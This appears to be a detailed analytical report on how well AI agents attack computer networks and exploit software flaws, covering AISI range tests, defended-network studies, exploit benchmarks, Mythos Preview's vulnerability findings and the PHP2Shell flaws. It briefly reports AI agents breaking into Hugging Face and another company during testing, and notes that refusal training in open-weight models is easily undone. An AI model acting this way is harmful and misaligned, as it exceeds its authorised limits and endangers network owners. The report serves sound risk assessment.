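| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not finished (average of 16 steps out of 32) | Not finished |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts (average of 22 steps) | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts, later given as 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of Cooling Tower, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. AISI found that the later version, which had the same name, was better at hacking. Tests of an early version can therefore understate the abilities of the model a developer eventually releases.

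### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with any true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in just under 3% of ten-attempt tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three times or fewer about as rarely. Statisticians usually set the limits of the range where results become this unlikely.

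| Result | Compatible true success rates |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The discrepancy between AISI's two figures for GPT-5.5 therefore hardly matters, and neither figure is good evidence that GPT-5.5 was weaker than the first version of Mythos Preview. Even the rise from three successes to six between the two versions of Mythos Preview is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time by chance. The later version probably was better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, but the results on The Last Ones cannot show by how much.

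The difference on Zero Energy is much clearer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts and failed them all, two equally capable models would produce such a split about once in 455 comparisons.

All these calculations assume that attempts do not affect one another. RAND saw one model save time and money by using progress another model had already made in the same system. If testers do not reset a range completely between runs, later successes may partly depend on earlier agents' work.

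### Reliability over 32 steps

Small improvements in reliability can greatly increase a model's chance of finishing a long attack. Suppose a model has the same chance, *p*, of getting each of the 32 steps right, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing is then *p*³².

| Reliability at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
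| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |

On these assumptions, a model that finishes 30% of the time gets about 96% of steps right. To finish 60% of the time, it needs to get about 98% right, which means cutting its failure rate per step by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%. Steady progress on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in completed attacks.

The steps are probably not independent, though. Some are harder than others, and a model that misunderstands the network's layout can get several in a row wrong. If every step had been equally hard, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would have completed about 18 steps on average across all attempts, and about 12 in the attempts that failed. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps overall and about 18 in its seven failed attempts. Ten attempts are too few to be sure, but the results fit a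 network where the early steps were fairly easy and a few difficult ones came later.

In the extreme case, the model always succeeds at 31 steps and succeeds at the one remaining hard step 30% of the time. It again finishes 30% of its attempts, but more care on the other 31 steps would not help. If it learned to do the hard step reliably, its completion rate would jump from 30% to almost 100%.

Agents can also recover from a failure. An agent that tries the wrong password can look for another, so how reliably it completes a step depends partly on how many attempts it gets.

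### What a larger token budget buys

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are mostly a little shorter than a word. Testers limit how many tokens an agent may use in an attempt, which restricts how long it can explore, reason and retry. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per challenge when it compares models over time. It allowed up to 50 million for the practitioner and expert challenges in April, and 100 million for The Last Ones.

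The token limit can determine whether a model passes a test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, solved five of the six longest challenges on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 also solved the sixth every time. A tester who had only run the model with the limit would have wrongly concluded that it lacked the skill to solve that challenge reliably.

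On the simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens also increased progress, by up to 59% among seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker can get this improvement by spending more money, without any extra skill. According to AISI, recent models benefit more from larger budgets than older models do.

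But newer models also get further with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The success on Zero Energy is also hard to attribute to a large number of tokens, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million, less than the 100 million that AISI had allowed on the much easier range in April.

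An attacker can also spend money on repeated attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. AISI's 100-million-token runs with Opus 4.6 cost about $85 each, so five would cost about $425. But on a real network, the first failure might alert the victim, and the same obstacle might stop all five attempts.

AISI's scores show what a model achieved in a particular set-up, not necessarily the most it could do. AISI uses fairly simple scaffolding, and it acknowledges in its Zero Energy report that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results.

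### Measuring tasks in human time

To track progress across many models, AISI converts success rates into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability. It measures length by the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short challenges and used experts' estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

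That figure is the time a person would need, and the model may take more or less. It also applies only to tasks like those in the set. Models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The difference adds up quickly:

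| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to go from 16-minute to 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 23 months |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six challenges that AISI expected to take a person more than eight hours, and it solved them on every attempt. Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 little more than six months before it announced Mythos Preview. Comparing the two models exaggerates the pace of progress somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacking model of its time, but progress was still faster than a doubling time of 4.7 months would predict.

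AISI did not calculate a new doubling time from these two models, and wrote that their results might be an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its longest challenge takes a person 12 hours, so when a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, testers can tell that its time horizon is long, but not whether it is 15 hours or 50. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate time horizons. The limit allows AISI to compare the models, but the results understate what the newest ones can do.

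The estimates for long tasks are also the least certain. Only six challenges take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. If experts overestimated how long these challenges take people, the time horizons are too high as well. The trend before Mythos Preview is more certain, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. METR's results for software engineering, a related but broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The similar pace on different tasks makes it less likely that AISI's choice of challenges produced the trend.

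Zero Energy does not provide a newer figure. AISI bases its time horizons on the short challenges because it had only two ranges when it made the estimates. GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent 15.4 hours on Zero Energy, but that is the model's working time and can't be compared with the 20 human hours for The Last Ones.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers cannot withdraw or monitor open-weight models, so the time these models take to match the best closed ones is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can get similar capabilities without similar safeguards.

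AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model it compared was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which Hugging Face used to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short challenges as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated network The Last Ones, it only got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

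DeepSeek's V4-Pro had a larger gap between the two kinds of test: it was comparable to Opus 4.5 on short challenges but did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind at carrying out a long attack than at its individual steps. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than challenges. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task.

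Models that are only a few months behind can be much less skilled. GLM-5.2 matched the best models of February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made a large advance in April, before GLM-5.2 came out. AISI warns that its figures are not a prediction of whether open-weight models will make the same advance. If they took a year to match Mythos Preview, the lag would then be 12 months, even though they matched the February models after only four.

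Price is a reason for attackers to accept a weaker model:

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token range run |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

One run with Opus costs about as much as 70 with V4-Pro. The extra runs would not help an attacker with a step that V4-Pro can never do, but they could help a great deal with one that it sometimes gets right. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said attackers' costs had fallen largely because they could combine freely available attack software with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones.

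Newer open-weight models have narrowed the difference on at least some tests. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed. It scored 32% on a measure where GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But on 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. Its overall rating is fairly uncertain because the testers could run only some of their evaluations on it.

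Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the evaluation, TechInformed reports. AISI found that safeguards barely impeded its own tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. It also points out that people with a model's parameters can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

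## Whether the results carry over to defended networks

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over AISI's simulated company network. AISI concluded that the model could by itself attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms.

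AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response, but its ranges still had neither when it later compared open-weight models with closed ones. Zero Energy, its hardest range, was better built, but how well a range is built is separate from how defenders respond to an attack in progress.

### What the missing defences would change

Defensive tools block some steps of an attack outright. If Brindlecote, the invented furniture maker, locks an account after five wrong passwords, an agent that relies on guessing has to find another way in. Antivirus software may delete a program the agent has just installed.

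Active defenders change the network during the attack. An agent may spend an hour collecting passwords that someone then resets, or lose access to a machine when someone disconnects it. In a range without defenders, whatever the agent learns stays true until the test ends.

When a range doesn't penalize agents for setting off alarms, a careless attack scores as well as a careful one. An agent that tries 500 wrong passwords loses only time, so it can earn a high score with methods that would get a real intruder noticed within minutes.

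Even a small risk of discovery adds up over a long attack. Suppose a model would finish a 32-step attack 60% of the time on an undefended network. On a defended one, each step also carries a fixed chance that someone notices and throws the attacker out:

| Chance of being thrown out at each step | Chance of finishing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 5% | 12% |
| 10% | 2% |

The calculation assumes that defenders act on an alarm immediately, but many don't. Hugging Face, for example, did not lock out the last of OpenAI's agents until two days after the break-in.

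AISI also tested several leading models on a copy of its own computer systems, with the same detection systems in place. Every model found weaknesses worth fixing. A professionally run network can therefore have weaknesses that a model can find, though this result doesn't show that a model could exploit one unnoticed.

### Tests with AI defenders

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent attack the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. The attacker in every defended test was Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished AISI's company network. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, and the rest work for CYBER RANGES, which sells simulated networks and supplied two of the networks in the study.

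On two simpler networks, where each session lasted an hour, the outcome depended on how many machines the defenders covered:

| Network | No defender | One machine defended | Every machine defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | None |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 | None |

A single defender controlling all the machines worked as well as a separate defender on each, and it cost only $1.31 to $6.41 per session. But on the larger network, the defenders blocked connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. A real company could not do that to its online shop, but the score did not penalize the outage because it counted only captured flags.

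The two networks from CYBER RANGES were more realistic, and the results were less tidy:

| Network | Defender | Machines the attacker took | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 11 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Technology company | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | None | 16 | About 48 hours, over several sessions |
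| Healthcare provider and government agency | Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 hours 39 minutes |

At the technology company, Opus 4.6 slowed the attacker a great deal but did not stop it from taking control of the company's central Windows accounts. The defender had left its own monitoring system poorly secured, and the attacker exploited this. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes instead of two hours, but later locked itself out of its own machine and made no measurable difference to the result.

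The two zeros for the second network are less decisive than they look. Without a defender, the attacker took only three machines in its first session of a little over four hours. It might also have done better in the defended tests if the researchers had given it several more sessions. In the alias2-mini test, the defender put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. The researchers attribute the zero in that test mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place. The Opus 4.6 defender deserves more credit for its result, since it noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and shut it out 16 minutes later.

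According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% appears to come from the defended technology company, where the attacker took six machines, compared with 11 without a defender. The range leaves out the weaker defensive set-ups, in which the attacker captured 60 to 70% of the flags or took as many machines as it did without a defender.

Several conditions favoured the defenders. They had administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network, and on the two realistic networks they started 30 minutes before the attacker. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quieter opponent. Each result with a defender on the realistic networks comes from a single test, so another run could have gone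 differently.

The researchers argue that attackers and defenders will improve together because both can use the same models, but their results suggest that this depends heavily on how people deploy the models. With Opus 4.6 on both sides of the 30-machine network, the attacker captured between 0 and 21 flags, depending on which machines the defenders controlled. SecurityBrief US reports that in a separate benchmark from the company Simbian, leading models fell well short of defending on their own.

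### Realistic websites and internal networks

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) made the attacker's task more realistic in other ways. It tested six AI systems on 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, then on eight internal networks with 156 machines in total. Only 43 of those machines were part of a route through a network. Some networks had antivirus software, honeypots (decoy systems for catching intruders) or a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious activity.

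GPT-5.5 did best. Given only a starting address, it completed an average of 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal-network tasks. The other five systems averaged between 6% and 15% on the internal networks. With detailed hints about the weaknesses, GPT-5.5's scores rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the internal networks.

The agents wasted time on machines with nothing to exploit, and often failed to search machines they had taken over for information that would have helped them go further. They adapted when antivirus software removed their programs, but they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that such systems are not yet reliable attackers from start to finish.

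The low scores are hard to attribute to the defences alone, because the networks were also full of dead ends. The agents had at most two hours per task, and at most 500 steps on the internal networks. Some of the models kept their safeguards, and the researchers left out 12 attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. An attacker with more time and fewer restrictions could probably do better, at least on networks where nobody responds to the attack.

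### How far agents get after the first break-in

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, built simulated networks automatically by linking known vulnerabilities into routes of three machines. They kept 1,148 networks in which an AI agent with instructions had completed the whole route. These contain 287 different routes, each in four network sizes. Four models then had one attempt at each network, lasting up to an hour. In the main test they knew which services to attack and which vulnerabilities those services had:

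| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Share of first break-ins that went all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Between about a quarter and a half of the attacks that got in therefore stalled before the end. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a gap between getting in and keeping an attack going, but their figures do not show that the later machines were harder. Kimi K3 succeeded on the first machine in 74% of cases. When it did, it went on to the second machine 87% of the time, and it went on from the second to the third at the same rate. The other models also did better, on average, at the later steps.

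Because losses accumulate with each machine, Kimi K3 would complete a route of ten machines about 21% of the time if it kept up the same rate. The true figure may be a little higher or lower, because attacks that pass the first machine are not a random selection.

These tests had no active defenders. Increasing the number of visible machines from about seven to about 50 reduced the rate of complete success by roughly 10 percentage points, but increased the time the agents took by 71 to 84%. The extra time would matter more in a defended network, because defenders would have longer to notice the agents.

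The information given to the models made the largest difference. Kimi K3 completed 15.4% of the routes when it was given only an address and an objective, 20.1% with a map of the network, and 55.7% when it was also given the services, vulnerabilities and necessary passwords. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what to attack. GPT-5.6 Luna came last, but this is weak evidence that it lacks skill, because it gave up earlier than the others and the researchers counted refusals as failures.

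A smaller study of older models, *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), also found that guidance helps. It tested agents on a Windows network with security software. When an expert supplied a nine-step plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every step in 17 minutes. When the model had to make its own plan, it worked for 199 minutes and completed 16 of its 20 planned tasks, but did not gain access to the final target. On a harder scenario, no model finished even with an expert's plan. The researchers report only the best run for each set-up, so typical results were probably worse.

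These comparisons matter for judging attacks that a person supervises. An attacker who already knows a victim's network can supply the information that agents have the most trouble getting, so a test in which the agent must carry out the whole attack on its own may understate what the two can do together.

### Whether tests overstate or understate the danger

Those who think tests overstate the danger argue that real networks have defenders who respond to attacks. The best evidence for this is that Opus 4.6 captured nothing in tests where defenders covered every machine. The noise that agents made in both studies with defences also supports the argument, because a test range that doesn't penalise noise hides this weakness.

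But the argument holds only if somebody is watching the network and can act quickly. Brindlecote might have good security software but nobody on duty at night. The case of the defended technology company also shows that one oversight can undo a lot of good work. The attacker in those tests was an older model than the ones that solved Zero Energy, so current models may succeed where it failed.

Tests may instead understate the danger, because real attackers can try again, choose weak targets and run many agents at once. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of internal-network tasks on an average attempt and 43.9% at least once in three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 31.7% chance of success, three attempts would have completed about 68% of the tasks. The model apparently kept failing at the same obstacles, so retrying against one network has limited value.

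Moving on to another victim may work better. Suppose an attacker tries 20 companies, and the agent has a 2% chance of success at each of the 18 with good defences and a 60% chance at each of the two with almost none. The attacker can expect between one and two break-ins, about three-quarters of them at the two weak companies. Good defences protect the companies that have them but hardly affect this attacker's income.

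Low prices make this approach practical. Even if every company had good defences and each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, an attacker would need 50 attempts on average to get into one. At $85 each, which is what AISI paid for a long run with Opus, 50 attempts would cost about $4,250. A much cheaper open-weight model would be enough if its chances were similar. Real breaches during testing show how uneven security is. In one, an Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 internet addresses and got into one company.

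The evidence on whether using more agents helps is mixed. It probably helped in the breach of Hugging Face. But when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared one agent with groups of agents on an undefended practice network, both captured 14 of 27 flags. A group that seemed to have captured 19 had looked up published solutions. More agents also create more activity that defenders could detect, which could be a serious drawback on a monitored network.

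Both arguments can be right because they concern different victims. Tests on undefended networks probably overstate a model's chance of breaking into a particular well-run organisation. They are a better guide to the risk for organisations whose networks nobody monitors, and may understate the total harm from an attacker willing to break into any of them.

### Official and industry warnings

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US (the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners) issued a joint warning, which the NSA published as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They predicted that advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, on a timeline of months rather than years.

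The statement contains no data to support that timeline. The agencies have no AI products to sell and may have intelligence they cannot publish, but readers cannot assess that intelligence. The statement is also unclear about what would happen within months. The results on Zero Energy less than six months later support the prediction if the agencies meant that models would become much better at attacking networks, but the public evidence is weaker if they meant widespread damage.

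They advise connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates faster, replacing unsupported software, restricting access and rehearsing the response to a breach. They point out that none of this is new. The advice fits the test results fairly well, since strong passwords and existing protections held off an attacker even when the AI defender was looking in the wrong place.

On 27 August, OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations published an open letter with a similar message, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The letter predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and names hospitals and water treatment plants among the organisations at risk. But it also describes a "defenders' window", a period when AI can help repair weaknesses that have built up over years.

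According to *百余家科技巨头联名警告* (吕, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, the signatories point to excessive permissions, unpatched software, weak login checks, outdated systems and understaffed security teams. These are good reasons to think many networks are vulnerable, but they don't show how fast attacks will increase. The report also mentions a recent warning from US agencies that attackers were using AI-written exploit scripts to study industrial controllers found in water and power plants. That is closer to direct evidence, although it concerns preparation rather than successful attacks.

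The letter asks governments to coordinate and fund defence, and companies to make it a priority for their top leaders. It asks AI developers to give defenders their strongest models during major incidents, along with money and training. It includes no timetable or investment commitments.

Many of the signatories would benefit from what they recommend. AI developers could gain customers if hospitals and utilities adopted their models for defence, and security companies sell the tools that organisations would need. According to Yicai, the signatories ask AI developers to help defenders but do not ask them to limit the models they release. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) notes that the letter appeared a day after OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to the Hugging Face breach.

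Other signatories have more to lose from attacks than to gain from selling protection. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* lists major banks and Hugging Face among them. Their support makes it less likely that the letter is only marketing, although public funding for defence would cut their costs too.

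## Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

Most simulated networks contain weaknesses that their builders put there, but since April 2026 AI developers have also reported finding thousands of previously unknown flaws in real software. A newly found flaw does not by itself let anyone break in, and models differ a good deal in how close they can come to turning one into a working attack.

### Finding, proving and exploiting

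Suppose the program behind Brindlecote's online shop has a mistake in its code. Someone first has to notice it, by reading the code or by feeding the program odd inputs until it crashes. They then have to work out whether it matters, because some mistakes can only be triggered by an administrator and others just stop the program for a moment. An attacker also needs an exploit that uses the mistake to do something useful, such as run commands on the shop's server.

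Finding flaws and exploiting them require different skills. The search for flaws is easy to divide among many copies of a model, each reading a different part of the code. Writing an exploit is usually one long task in which each step depends on exactly how the program behaves as it runs, and modern computers have defences designed to make those steps fail. A software maker can often fix a flaw without writing an exploit for it.

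Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at triggering known flaws than at exploiting them. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, it scored 74% on CyberGym, where an agent has to crash a program using a known flaw. On ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were working on in July, it exploited only 15 of 898 flaws. Harder targets explain little of the difference, because ExploitGym's 520 flaws in ordinary programs come mostly from the CyberGym collection, and Opus 4.6 exploited only 12 of those 520.

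A high score for exploitation doesn't show that a model can find flaws either, because the testers hand it the flaw.

### What the main benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | What the agent has to work with | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Descriptions of 1,507 past vulnerabilities | Crash the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one |
| ExploitBench | Descriptions of 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, with standard defences on | Gain as many as possible of 16 kinds of control, up to running its own code |
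| ExploitGym | Descriptions of 898 flaws, with inputs that trigger them | Run code without permission, using the assigned flaw |

CyberGym is no longer much use for comparing the best models. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of its tasks are described too vaguely to solve, and considers Mythos Preview's score close to the maximum. ExploitBench still shows differences between models. Its tasks appear to be the Chrome tasks on which the strongest models ran their own code but Kimi K3 never did.

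Wang and colleagues first ran ExploitGym with the standard defences off, then repeated the tasks each model had solved with the defences on:

| Model | Flaws exploited, defences off | Of those, exploited with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
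| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The second column of figures is the better guide to attacks on up-to-date machines, because those machines normally have such defences. The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's.

These scores date from May, and current models can probably do better. Each model had one two-hour attempt per flaw. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still producing new exploits at the end. By July, OpenAI's models together had solved most of the tasks, although under OpenAI's looser rules.

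GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, including the failures. That comes to about $260 for each working exploit.

People chose the flaws, described them and supplied the inputs that trigger them. The agents then worked without help. The comparison between the top two models isn't perfectly even, because Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions and Wang and colleagues worked with Anthropic to get its results.

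The researchers also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's usual filters switched on. The filters blocked every attempt, 88% of them before the agent had used any tools. This is good evidence that the filters stop a customer who simply asks for an exploit. It is much weaker evidence about how they handle an attacker who disguises the request, because the researchers used their ordinary prompts.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

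On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It claimed that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. The company offered the model to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. The first participants in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation.

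Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

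Outsiders cannot check most of the 10,000. By convention, researchers keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days so that its maker can repair it. Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read:

| Stage, as of 22 May | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by six outside security firms | 1,752 |
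| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

About 91% of the checked flaws were real, but only 62% of those Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were confirmed at that severity. Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 flaws would eventually be confirmed as high or critical. This assumes that unchecked flaws will be confirmed at the same rate as checked ones, which may be wrong if the checkers began with the most convincing.

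The model searched for the flaws, but people did much of the other work. Anthropic chose the projects, security firms reproduced most of the flaws before anyone reported them, and maintainers had to write or approve the repairs. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, but that average presumably covers only the flaws already repaired, which would leave out the slowest cases.

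Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. It also objects that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without details. The complaint about details is fair, though publishing them early would have helped attackers. The low number of patches is weak evidence against the model, because most of the reported flaws were still within the 90-day period. It is better evidence that flaws take more effort to fix than to find.

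### Epoch AI's review

In June, Epoch AI examined whether Mythos Preview was as large an advance as Anthropic claimed. It combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the trend predicted for a model released seven months later (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval: one to five months).

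The review also gives two reasons why some testers had found the two models about equal. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. AISI's later results also showed that the early version was weaker.

The evidence for a real jump in exploitation is strong because the jump appears on several tests from different organisations. The size of the lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because the two intervals overlap. Epoch AI had to estimate what share of ExploitGym flaws are exploitable, but its results hardly changed across estimates of 50% or more.

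Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery and knew of no benchmark for it that still separates the best models. It looked instead at how many high and critical vulnerabilities 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

That rise coincides with Project Glasswing, but also with a large rise in spending. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million worth of free use. If partners searched three or four times as hard as before, an older model might have produced much the same increase. The same problem affects Mozilla's comparison with Opus 4.6. A fair test would give both models the same code and budget.

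Epoch AI cites two other reasons for doubt. First, the security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is fairly weak evidence, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Second, Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners already, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws better than those earlier tools.

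One real flaw in five reports on curl is compatible with the 91% in Anthropic's open-source search, because the share of valid reports depends partly on how many flaws there are to find. Suppose a model raises four false alarms in any large program. If it also finds 96 real flaws, 96% of its reports are valid. If the program has only one flaw left that the model can find, the share falls to 20%. The curl result may therefore mean that earlier tools had already found nearly all the flaws the model could find, as Epoch AI suggests, or that curl never had many such flaws.

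There is also some evidence of progress in finding flaws. In one of Anthropic's private tests, models have to find a flaw themselves and at least crash the program with it. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage probably comes mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Both save people time, and being able to write exploits should help a model with both, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

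Later evidence supports the finding about exploitation. In July, OpenAI's agents used a zero-day vulnerability to get online without a person steering them. But the test was so large that it provides little evidence of how few resources a model needs to find such a flaw.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, PHP's developers issued an emergency release to fix two vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server.

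The discovery took more than two years, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024 a developer fixing another problem noticed the first signs of one of the flaws. The security team suspected that an attacker could exploit it but could not find a way to do it. Every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software, and the team could not agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months.

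In August 2026 a researcher at Calif, a security firm, showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day, and the security company Wiz reported more ways to attack it two weeks later. The fix then became the Foundation's top priority. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the problem before attackers did.

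The claim is reasonable for the attack but not for the flaw, which a person had noticed in 2024. The audits proved that the flaw mattered. People also chose PHP as the target, checked the reports and wrote the fix. The Foundation doesn't say how much of Calif's work AI did.

Earlier in the year, the Foundation also had PHP scanned with Claude Mythos. It credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, not that scan, with making the danger clear. This fits Epoch AI's doubt that Mythos was far ahead at finding flaws, though PHP is only one program and the Foundation does not describe how thorough the scan was.

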